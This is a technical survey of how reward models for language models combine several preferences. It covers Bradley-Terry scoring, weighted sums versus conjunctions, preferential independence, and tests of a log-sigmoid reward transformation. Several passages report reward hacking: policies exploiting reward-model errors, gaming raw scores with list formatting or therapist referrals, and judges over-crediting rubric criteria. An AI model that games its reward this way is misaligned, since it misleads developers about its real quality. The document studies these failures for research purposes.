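# Do reward models combine preferences correctly? Generalization from single preferences to new combinations

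## Reward models and the ways preferences combine

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers of language models rely on these scores because no one has a formula for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. Lambert (2025) describes the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score well.

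People usually want several things from a response at once. Twenty preferences can form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and no developer collects comparisons for all of them. A reward model will therefore have to score combinations that were not in its training data.

### Learning from pairs

Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that a person chose. Most reward models connect scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

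P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. A difference of 3 would give 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the 73% example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, and the correction is larger when they chose B.

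Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A 4 from a reward model for brevity and a 4 from a reward model for citation therefore have no common zero point. Adding the two scores is still safe because the arbitrary amounts shift every response to a prompt equally, but taking the lower of the two is not.

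Labels can also combine different users' preferences without showing it. Suppose 60% of users mildly prefer a short answer, 40% badly need a sourced one, and the data do not record which kind of user was asking. The short answer wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, even if the sourced answer would do more good on average. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof that Bradley-Terry training ranks alternatives by their average probability of winning (the Borda count), not by expected utility, when preferences depend on context the learner does not observe and the training pairs are drawn uniformly.

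### Using the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which generates n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from its ordinary responses. The standard measure of this drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the drift is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for the best of sixteen.

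The other main use is training. Here the language model is called the policy, and the developer maximizes its average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Rafailov and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: it stops the policy from wandering off to responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate. The problem has a known exact solution. Writing π₀ for the starting policy, x for the prompt and y for the response, the best policy is

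π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert derives it by rearranging the objective. Apart from a term that the policy cannot affect, the objective equals −β times the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution, and that divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two coincide.

Training multiplies each response's original probability by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty strength, β. When β is 1, one extra point of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. When β is 0.1, the same point makes it about 22,000 times as likely. A small mistake in a combined score can therefore have a large effect on an optimized policy.

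Reward models come in three main types. A scalar reward model is a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. A generative reward model is a judge model that evaluates the response in words or answers a question such as whether the response is good, and the probability of "Yes" can then serve as the score. An implicit reward model is an ordinary language model whose reward for a response is calculated from the equation above, as β times the logarithm of the response's probability under that model divided by its probability under the starting policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains this type directly on comparisons. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, divides reward models in much the same way.

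Whether a reward model is scalar or implicit can affect how it generalizes. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types from the same six language models on the same comparisons. The implicit models ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately than the scalar ones, but did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new domains for both. These tests changed the wording and subject matter of the responses, but did not cover new combinations of familiar preferences.

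### Four kinds of combination

Suppose a library runs a chat assistant and asks that its answers be brief, cite sources and avoid medical advice. A user asks how caffeine affects sleep. Response A is three well-sourced sentences, one of which tells the user to take melatonin. Response B runs to a few paragraphs, sources about half its claims and drops a hint about cutting down on coffee. Response C is a long essay, also half sourced, with no advice at all. Imagine that a perfect judge scores them from 0 to 10, with 5 as the pass mark:

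| Response | Brief | Cites sources | Avoids medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 10 |

If the library requires all three (a conjunction), only B passes. A graded version of the same rule ranks responses by their lowest score, which gives the order B, A, C.

A weighted trade-off adds up the scores. With equal weights, the averages are 7.0 for A, 5.7 for C and 5.3 for B. A comes first despite giving medical advice, because its brevity and sources make up for it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this compensation as a weakness of the standard weighted-sum reward: a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward on easier ones. Giving half the weight to avoiding medical advice changes the order to C, A, B. But no set of weights puts B first, so a developer who wants the conjunction cannot get it here by tuning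 weights. The point halfway between A and C is 5.5, 7 and 6.5, which beats B on every preference, so A or C has a higher weighted sum than B under any weights.

In a conditional combination, the value of satisfying one preference depends on another. The library might judge a response by its citations if it gives medical advice, and by its brevity otherwise. A then scores 9, B scores 5 and C scores 2, so the order is A, B, C.

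Under a priority rule, a second preference matters only where the first leaves a tie. If avoiding medical advice comes first, the order is C, B, A, and the other two preferences have no effect, because exact ties between fine-grained scores are rare. If the library looks only at pass marks, B and C tie on both medical advice and citation, so brevity decides between them and the order becomes B, C, A.

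Those rules and their variants produce all six possible orders of the three responses from the same nine scores. In this example, the single preferences do not determine the combined one, so someone has to supply the rule for combining them. Whether single preferences can ever determine the combined one depends on further assumptions.

### What makes a combination new

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, and researchers measure it with a held-out test. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, specify that no combination in the test set may appear in training, but every part and every combining rule must. For example, "jump twice and turn left" is a fair test for a model trained on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left".

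Applied to reward models, the test would train a model on preferences about brevity, citation and medical advice, then on some pairs of them, and hold out one pair for the final evaluation. A reward model trained only on single preferences has no examples of how to combine them. It has to get the rule from a formula or a written instruction, or else fall back on whatever default the underlying language model already has. A wrong score in that situation may mean only that the model was never given the intended rule.

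Held-out tests also vary widely in difficulty. On SCAN, a benchmark of simple navigation commands, Fu and Liu's fine-tuned Llama model got 69% of answers right when the test combined "turn left" with other commands in new ways, but 12% when the test required outputs of a new length. Similarly, a reward model that handles a new pair of preferences may fail when it has to combine six preferences at once.

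The word "unseen" often refers to something weaker than generalization from single preferences to new combinations. In *One Model for All* (2026), unseen preferences are new sets of weights over rewards the model was already trained on, and the aggregation rule is still a weighted sum. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of 1,097 instances, tests whether reward models give higher scores to responses that fit the demands in a user's query. A model must do this to combine preferences correctly, but doing it isn't sufficient.

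### Two sources of wrong scores

Suppose the library requires all three preferences and the reward model still ranks A first. The model may have failed to detect that the melatonin sentence is medical advice, which is a verification error, a misjudgment of a single preference. Or it may have given A the correct 3 and then let the two 9s outweigh it, which is a composition error. Both errors produce the same final ranking, but fixing a verification error requires a better judge, while fixing a composition error requires a different way of combining the scores.

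Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated verification error by keeping the way criteria were combined fixed. They scored the same responses twice with the same written criteria and weights, once with the judge model used in training and once with a panel of three stronger models, so any gap between the scores had to come from the verdicts on single criteria. In 32.9% of the 53,447 cases where the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it, the criterion required two things and the judge had accepted one as enough. These count as verification errors because the rubric lists each criterion as a single item. If the rubric had listed the two requirements separately, the same mistakes might have counted as composition errors, so the boundary between the two kinds of error depends partly on how finely the rubric divides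 the preferences.

Composition error can also arise when every verdict is right. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that score each criterion by the log-odds of answering "Yes" rather than "No", with the scores combined by a plain average. They define a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that satisfy it minus the average score of those that do not. Gains vary because judges are more decisive about some criteria than others. Suppose the gain is 4 for brevity, 4 for citation and 20 for avoiding medical advice. A response that is brief and sourced gets 8 points, while one that only avoids medical advice gets 20. The second response wins even though it satisfies fewer criteria, the weights are equal and the judge has made no mistake.

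Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between any two responses exactly into three terms. The first reflects how many more criteria one response satisfies, the second the unequal gains, and the third the remaining noise in the scores. In the example, the first term favors the better response by 3.1 points and the second favors the worse one by 7.1. With Mistral-7B as the judge on the PointRubric dataset, the reward ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when unequal gains favored the better response and 86.4% when they worked against it. Equalizing the gains lowered the share of groups in perfect order from 75.3% to 70.3%, even when the true labels were used to do it, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

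### Isolating composition error

Research on reasoning offers a template for testing how reward models combine preferences. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues first documented in 2022, as the share of cases in which a model gets both parts right but the whole wrong. A model may get a part right by luck, so *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes a case only if the model gives the right fact consistently across several phrasings and also answers each sub-question correctly alone. Requiring consistency removed 15% to 44% of the cases that passed the sub-question check. In the remaining cases, three models with nearly equal knowledge of the single facts failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that joined two facts. Only 17 to 25 of these questions per model passed both checks, so the percentages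 are imprecise.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, went further and gave models the correct answers to the parts. They tested six models on 354 mathematics problems. In 33% to 48% of cases, a model could solve every tested step alone but still failed the full problem when given a plan and the answers to those steps. Removing likely grading errors lowered this to 24% to 37%. They never tested the final step, which joins the others, on its own because its answer would have given away the solution, so some of these failures may come from a hard last step.

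Neither experiment involved reward models, but both designs could be applied to them. An experimenter would first have the reward model score each response on each single preference, with the preference worded several ways, and keep only the responses it judges correctly every time. The experimenter would then state a combining rule and have the model rank those same responses on combinations that were present in training and combinations that were held out. Errors on the trained combinations measure composition error in general, and any additional errors on the held-out combinations measure the failure to generalize. With a generative reward model, the experimenter can also write the correct verdicts into the prompt, as Wang and colleagues did with step answers, and see whether the errors persist.

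A test also needs pairs that the rules rank differently. In the library example, comparing A and C can show whether a reward model follows equal weights or the priority rule, because equal weights rank A higher and the priority rule ranks C higher. Both rules rank C above B, so comparing those two wouldn't distinguish the rules.

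## When single preferences determine the combined preference

In the library example, nine exact scores from a perfect judge did not determine the order of the responses until someone chose a rule for combining them. Sometimes even a rule is not enough. A developer cannot compute the probability that a response satisfies every preference from the separate probabilities alone. Adding up the values of the preferences can also give the wrong order if satisfying one preference changes the value of another. Single preferences do determine the combined one under certain assumptions, many of which decision theorists worked out in the 1960s and 1970s.

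### The probability of satisfying both

Suppose 80 of 100 readers find a response brief enough, and 70 of the same 100 find it well sourced. At most 70 can find it both, since all of those readers must approve of the sourcing. At least 50 must find it both, because 20 readers reject the length and 30 reject the sourcing, which makes at most 50 who reject anything. For any two probabilities p and q,

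max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

These are the Boole–Fréchet bounds. They cannot be tightened without further information, because the probability can equal either bound, depending on how often the two judgments agree. If the judgments are independent, the probability is the product of their individual probabilities, here 0.56.

Independence often fails because readers differ. Suppose a lenient half of the readers approve the length with probability 0.95 and the sourcing with probability 0.9, while a strict half approve them with probabilities 0.65 and 0.5. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.7, but if the two judgments are independent within each half, the probability of both rises from 0.56 to 0.59. If the half that is lenient on length is instead strict on sourcing, and vice versa, it falls to 0.53.

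This can change a ranking. Suppose a second response has probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. It satisfies both preferences with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, or 0.54 if the preferences are independent. Multiplying ranks the first response higher, 0.56 to 0.54, but the true probabilities could be 0.5 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The range widens with more preferences. Six at 0.9 each give a combined probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, and ten give anywhere from 0 to 0.9. The range narrows when the single probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For example, two at 0.99 give at least 0.98.

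For this reason, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call recovering a logical AND from separate reward models "an impossible task" in the general case. Their formula assumes that judgments of a given response on different properties are independent.

### The value of satisfying both

Even when everyone agrees on which preferences a response satisfies, it can be unclear how much users will like the combination. Suppose users of the library's assistant like answers that open with a summary, and also like two-sentence answers, though somewhat less. They don't much like two-sentence answers that open with a summary, because these make the same point twice.

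| Response | True value | Sum of single preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Opens with a summary | 2 | 2 |
| Two sentences long | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 3 |

A reward model that learned from the first three kinds of response and adds will rank "both" first, though it belongs third of four. To see why the training data cannot prevent this, write the reward as

r = 2a + b + c·ab

where a and b are 1 if the response satisfies the preference and 0 if it does not, and c is the interaction. The true value of c is −2.5. But ab is zero for every response in the training data, so every value of c fits the training comparisons equally well. A million more comparisons of the same kinds would leave c just as uncertain. Adding the scores amounts to choosing zero.

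The mistake also affects averages, which matter because training maximizes average reward. Two policies might each open with a summary half the time and keep to two sentences half the time. The first does both in half of its answers and neither in the rest, while the second always does exactly one. The additive reward averages 1.5 for both policies, but the true average is 0.25 for the first and 1.5 for the second. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) uses the same kind of comparison, with health and wealth, to show that a utility function lacks additive independence. Additive independence means that only the separate probabilities of each attribute matter.

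### When adding scores is valid

The standard condition for addition is mutual preferential independence, which requires that preferences among the levels of any subset of attributes stay the same wherever the other attributes are fixed. In the library's case, how much brevity a user would give up for better sourcing could not depend on whether the answer contains medical advice. Smith and Dyer's *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (2021) states the theorem that, with three or more attributes, a sum can represent someone's preferences if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. It cites Debreu (1960) and a 1976 textbook by Keeney and Raiffa. *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) restates Debreu's version, which requires more than two essential attributes, meaning attributes that affect preference.

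With only two attributes, it isn't enough for each single preference to keep its direction, so the theorem needs an extra condition on trade-offs. Suppose a user rates brevity and sourcing from 1 to 3, and write (1, 2) for brevity 1 and sourcing 2. The user always wants more of each, prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1), and prefers (2, 3) to (3, 2). If their preferences follow a sum, we can add the two inequalities and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, which leaves (1, 3) above (3, 1). A user who instead prefers (3, 1) to (1, 3) can still always want more of each, but no scores for brevity and sourcing can be added to produce their ranking.

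The theorem also needs finely graded attributes. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to decisions with multiple criteria, that the proof depends on finding a gain on one attribute that exactly offsets a gain on another. Yes-or-no criteria have only two levels, so independence may not be sufficient for a sum, though it is still necessary.

Everyday preferences easily violate independence. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, and people who prefer pizza to steak but would rather not eat pizza two days in a row. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an evening outfit in which a red shirt looks better than a white one if the jacket and trousers match in color, but worse if they don't. The summary example also violates independence, because a summary improves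 a long answer but makes a two-sentence one worse.

Many decision analysts reply that such failures come from a poor choice of attributes. On this view, the diner's preference for variety should be a separate attribute. The library could also add "does not repeat itself" to its list, and a penalty of 2.5 for repetition would make the sum correct again. This remedy is practical because a reward model could learn the dislike of repetition from other answers that repeat themselves, but someone has to notice the interaction first.

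Independence also doesn't resolve conflicts between preferences. If a user prefers a₁ to a₂ and b₁ to b₂, regardless of the value of the other attribute, then a₁b₁ is the best combination and a₂b₂ the worst. But as Boutilier and colleagues note, those two preferences don't determine how a₁b₂ ranks against a₂b₁. Ranking them requires weights for the two attributes, measured in a common unit.

### Separately trained rewards have no common unit

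Scores can be summed without a common zero point. A minimum, a product or a pass mark does need one, but a developer can set it first, for instance by subtracting the score of a reference response. However, a sum still needs a common unit, which Bradley-Terry training does not provide.

The unit comes from the noise in annotators' choices. If annotators perceive the true difference in value between two responses, d, with a random error whose typical size is proportional to s, then under the Bradley-Terry model they choose the better response with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s)). The reward model therefore learns a difference of d/s. If s is 0.5 for brevity, which is easy to judge, and 2 for avoiding medical advice, which is harder, a true difference of 2 becomes 4 points on brevity and 1 point on medical advice. An equal-weight sum then counts brevity four times as heavily as avoiding medical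 advice, when it should count them equally. More comparisons would make both estimates more precise but would not change the four-to-one ratio.

There is indirect evidence that noise varies this much between criteria. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK talked to pairs of language models and compared them. They declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in 10% of comparisons on the overall winner. If a developer recorded ties as coin flips, a model could win at most 67.5% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, and 95% on the overall winner. That would cap the difference in score at about 0.7 points for the former and 2.9 for the latter. However, participants chose their own topics, so some of the ties probably reflect conversations in which safety never came up.

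Scales measured separately can fail to add up even without noise. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a term for consumption. These preferences are mutually independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a valid sum. But if an analyst asks this person which quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, without mentioning the other attributes, the natural answer is 0.6, whereas the additive scale puts the midpoint at 0.45.

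The resulting sum can rank options incorrectly. With consumption fixed, 36 years at quality 0.4 has a true value of 2.4, and 4 years at full quality has a value of 2. If the analyst rescales the two separate answers to run from 0 to 1 (for lives of up to 50 years) and adds them with equal weights, the 4 years score higher, 1.28 to 1.10. Adding separately measured scales also requires difference independence, which means that an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. This example violates that condition because better health is worth more in a longer life. A developer who trains one reward model per preference and sums them makes the same assumption.

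### Whether real judgments are additive

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied what goes wrong when researchers assume that evaluators combine criteria with a weighted sum. They assumed only that a better score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. They proved that for some rating functions that meet this condition, the mean squared error of weighted sums, sums of curved scales, and even sums that include products of criteria cannot fall below a fixed constant. The constant in their proof is only 1/18,432 on a scale where the maximum is 1, which corresponds to a typical error of under 1% of the rating range, so the proof does not show that the error is large.

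Their simulations show larger effects. When the true rating was the lower of two weighted scores (a graded conjunction), a weighted sum stopped improving after about 400 examples. With 1,000 examples, its error was more than 13 times that of their method, which can fit any nondecreasing function.

Kitch and Shah then tested their method on hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, where travelers rate the whole stay and six criteria, such as service and location. On 332,349 ratings from 2019, its prediction error was 11.6% lower than that of a weighted sum, and on three groups of travelers it was 8.0% to 8.3% lower. Most of the error came from variation between reviews that no function of the six scores could remove. Their method eliminated 54% to 69% of the rest. The learned curves flattened toward the top, so raising service from four stars to five hardly mattered, while raising it from one to two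 mattered a great deal. A sum of curved scales could produce that shape, so these results are stronger evidence against giving each score a fixed weight than against adding the criteria together.

Peer reviews provide more direct evidence that criteria interact. The 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, rate each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation and contribution, and from 0 to 10 overall. One extra point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. Of all the models Kitch and Shah tried, the weighted sum had the highest error on reviews set aside for testing.

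Even this does not prove that a sum would rank the papers wrongly. Squaring a sum, for example, makes each extra point worth more when the other scores are high, but it does not change the ranking. Reviewers also assign all the scores together, and some may adjust their scores on the individual criteria to fit a verdict they have already reached.

Addition assumes that there is a single utility function to break into parts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether language models' judgments fit any single utility function, additive or not. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, written descriptions of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others gave two priced offers and asked how much the second price would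 have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

The two kinds of answer should agree. If a model says the person would pay $500 for a room listed at $300 and $420 for one listed at $250, the gains are $200 and $170, so the second room should need a $30 discount to match the first. Each model answered 300 such questions 15 times, in nine groups defined by the type of item and the description. Ford and colleagues then estimated the dollar values that best fitted all the answers in each group. Each item could take any value, with no restriction on how its features combined.

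The tests rejected a single utility function in all nine groups for five of the six models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. The error remaining after the best fit averaged 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Depending on the model, the direct comparison differed detectably from the one implied by the single-item answers in 42% to 88% of cases, and the two clearly favored opposite offers in 2% to 12.5%. The models were more consistent when Ford and colleagues compared a direct answer with the sum of two smaller steps, but the two still differed detectably in 6% to 69% of cases.

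These experiments relied on the assumption that a dollar is worth the same at every price, and they had no human comparison group. The prices people state also shift with the wording of a question. The study did not test reward models, but it is relevant to how developers collect data for them. If a developer learns one preference from absolute scores and another from pairwise choices, there may be no single scale that reproduces both sets of answers.

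### Data and assumptions that settle the combination

For a conjunction, the simplest remedy is to keep each reader's verdicts together. If the same 100 people judge both length and sourcing, the developer can count how many approve of both. The developer has to estimate that number from an assumption, such as independence, if separate groups judge length and sourcing.

Learning an interaction requires examples of the combination itself. In the summary example, annotators could compare answers that satisfy both preferences with answers that satisfy neither. They would choose the answers that satisfy both 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.5 under the Bradley-Terry model. Adding the separate effects of the two preferences gives a difference of 3, so the interaction term c must be −2.5.

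The difficulty is that twenty yes-or-no preferences have 1,048,576 combinations. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) describes a compromise that Peter Fishburn proposed in 1967, a sum in which each term may depend on a small group of attributes. If only pairs interact, twenty preferences need 20 values for the single preferences and 190 for the pairs.

When preferences are additive, comparisons that make them conflict can supply the missing exchange rates. Smith and Dyer describe a doctor who is indifferent between a job paying $100,000 in Los Angeles and one paying $120,000 in Ann Arbor, so living in Los Angeles is worth $20,000 to her. Similarly, an annotator could say how many extra words they would accept for one more source. Combining 20 reward models would take only 19 such rates, provided each model's scale is already correct apart from its unit.

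Trade-off questions can also correct the scale. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a consultant choosing an office, who would accept five more minutes of commuting if the share of clients nearby rose from 70% to 78%. If the share started at 78%, it would have to rise to 88% for the consultant to accept the same five minutes. Both increases make up for the same extra commute, so they must have the same length on the scale for clients.

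People can also state an interaction directly. In a CP-net, the format that Boutilier and colleagues introduced, a user says which attributes affect a preference and what the preference is in each case. For example, a diner can rank all four combinations of soup and wine with three statements: they prefer fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. But such statements don't specify how to trade one attribute against another. Someone who prefers black for both jacket and trousers has not said whether they prefer a black jacket with white trousers to a white jacket with black trousers.

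None of these methods generalizes to a held-out pair on its own. A developer who learns how brevity interacts with summaries can't infer how brevity interacts with citations unless the two interactions share a cause, such as users' dislike of repetition.

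## Combining separately trained reward models by formula

A developer who has a separate reward model for each preference can score a new combination by putting the models' scores into a formula. This requires no training data for the combination, but the formula has to match how the preferences are meant to combine. According to Fan and colleagues, the default is still to add or average the raw scores, with weights if some criteria matter more.

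### Compensation in weighted sums

In a weighted sum, high scores can make up for a low one, as the library example showed. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a response with one disastrous score can get the same total as a response whose scores are all slightly low. Raising a satisfactory score also adds as much to the sum as raising an unacceptable one by the same amount.

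In an example from Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper on combining rewards, one response beats a reference response with probability 0.9 on each of two properties, say helpfulness and harmlessness. A second response has probabilities of 0.45 for helpfulness and 0.99 for harmlessness. Differences between Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. The first response has odds of 9 to 1 on both properties, which multiply to 81. The second has odds of 9 to 11 and 99 to 1, which also multiply to 81. The two responses therefore get the same total score, although the second loses on helpfulness more often than not.

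Odds also have no upper limit. A response with a 99.9% chance of beating the reference has about 10 times the odds of one with a 99% chance. When the penalty strength β is 1, training on the raw score therefore multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other's by about 10. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

Weighted sums have a practical advantage. A developer who has trained one policy per reward can approximate the policy for a linear combination by mixing the policies' outputs, without retraining (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*).

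### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues start by defining a response as good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

P(good) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Subtracting the reference score gives every prompt the same zero point.

The aim is a policy that responds as the starting policy would if its response were known to be good. By Bayes' rule, this policy's probabilities are proportional to π₀(y|x) · P(good), and raising P(good) to the power 1/β makes the adjustment stronger or weaker. Training on a utility u gives probabilities proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(u/β). The two expressions match if u is the logarithm of P(good), so

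u = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

With several properties, the aim becomes a response that is good on all of them. If the judgments are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability of this is a product. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

u = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y_ref,i))

In the example, the balanced response is good on both properties with probability 0.81, and the lopsided one with probability 0.45 × 0.99, or about 0.45. When β is 1, training raises the balanced response's probability by a factor about 1.8 times as large as the lopsided one's. When β is 0.1, it is about 395 times as large.

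This is because the slope of the transformed score with respect to reward is 1 − P(good), which falls from 0.55 at a probability of 0.45 to 0.01 at 0.99. Each term is also at most zero, so an excellent score on one property can add only a limited amount. However, one property can still compensate for the other when a response is far below both references. If one response is 3 points below on each property and another is 5 below on one and 1 below on the other, the raw sums tie, and the transformed sums favor the balanced response by a factor of only 1.25.

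The independence assumption can fail, as the previous section explained. In Wang and colleagues' example, the balanced response ranks higher even if the assumption fails, because its probability of being good on both properties is at least 0.8, while the lopsided response's is at most 0.45. But overlapping preferences can reverse a ranking. Suppose the library has reward models for "be brief" and "avoid padding", and every reader gives the same verdict on both. One response has probability 0.6 on each of these and 0.9 on citing sources, while another has 0.8 on each and 0.6 on citing sources. If the verdict on citations is independent of the shared verdict, the true probabilities of satisfying all three preferences are 0.54 and 0.48. The formula counts the shared verdict twice and gets 0.32 and 0.38, so it ranks the second response higher. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) also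 treats scores as probabilities, but combines them with a probabilistic graphical model, which can represent dependence between criteria.

The transformation also does not remove the effect of annotator noise on a reward model's unit. If a property is hard to judge, annotators might prefer even a clearly better response to the reference only 73% of the time. The formula treats the remaining 27% as the response's chance of failure, although part of it comes from annotators' mistakes.

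### The 2024 experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the formula on two Anthropic datasets in which people compared replies to the same conversation. One has about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness, and the other has about 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a separate reward model on half of each dataset, using T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model first fine-tuned on the preferred helpfulness replies. They trained it with reinforcement learning at several penalty strengths, using only helpfulness prompts, and also tried best-of-n selection with n up to 191.

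For harmlessness alone, the references were stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the fine-tuned model's scores on each prompt, from 64 sampled responses. The references for the combination were lower because satisfying both properties is harder. Best-of-n used the medians for both properties, while reinforcement learning used the 75th percentile for helpfulness. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, with the best of nine weightings.

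Wang and colleagues scored the responses with a larger reward model, T5-XXL, which was trained on the same preference data but never used to train the policy. A response won if it scored above the fine-tuned model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum at every level of drift from the starting policy, although they show the size of the gain only as curves. The gap was largest at high drift, where the weighted sum's results got worse as the policy exploited errors in the reward models. The transformed sum also did better in best-of-n and at low drift, where such exploitation is limited, and they attribute that part of the gain mainly to the conjunction.

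In tests on one property at a time, policies trained on raw helpfulness scores learned to format answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores learned to send users to a therapist or lawyer. The transformation reduced both behaviors. Both of its steps were necessary, since subtracting the reference alone made no difference and applying the log-sigmoid alone, with a fixed reference of zero, made results worse. The full transformation helped on single properties whether the judge was T5-XXL or a prompted PaLM-2 model.

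The combined test suited the transformed sum because the pass thresholds in best-of-n were the same medians the formula used as references. T5-XXL could also share some of the smaller models' errors because it was trained on the same data. Nobody asked people who wanted a reply to be both helpful and harmless which one they would choose. The experiment supports using the formula to get responses that pass two separate thresholds, but it did not test whether people's combined preference is a conjunction.

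### Later tests of the transformation

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the transformation on a single reward with Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. The transformation did not prevent reward hacking. The reward kept rising while the policy won a smaller and smaller share of comparisons against the fine-tuned starting model. After one pass through the data, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 47.6%, compared with 0.1% when raw rewards were used, but the policy was still slightly worse than the starting model.

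A sigmoid of the centered score, without the logarithm, won 70.8%. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded because very large values destabilize training. The log-sigmoid has an upper bound but no lower bound.

That result does not mean developers should add sigmoid scores when they want a conjunction. A sum of probabilities is the expected number of preferences satisfied, so a high probability for one preference can make up for a low probability for another. For example, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.99 have a higher sum than 0.6 and 0.6, but a lower product.

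Sigmoids can also erase useful differences between scores. In *SHIFT* (2026), a study of video generation, the reward models' scores were so large that the sigmoid pushed them close to 0 or 1. Samples for the same prompt then received almost the same reward, and training stalled. Training worked better there with raw scores and a limit on how far any one sample could move the policy.

### Products and minimums

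Multiplying the sigmoid scores ranks responses exactly as adding their logarithms does, but produces a reward between 0 and 1. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used the geometric mean, which is a root of the product, to train models that redesign drug molecules. Each task required the model to improve some properties of a molecule and keep others steady, and software predicted the properties.

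Before reinforcement learning, a Mistral model succeeded on 33.7% of molecules. Training on the plain average of the scores reduced this to 24.2%, while training on the geometric mean raised it to 39.7%. Rescaling each property with a sigmoid, so that the target always scored 0.5, raised it further to 48.9%. With a second training algorithm, the success rate was 9.5% for the average, 37.3% for a smooth version of the minimum, and 47.0% for the smooth minimum with rescaling. The average was used without rescaling in these comparisons, so mismatched scales may explain some of its failure.

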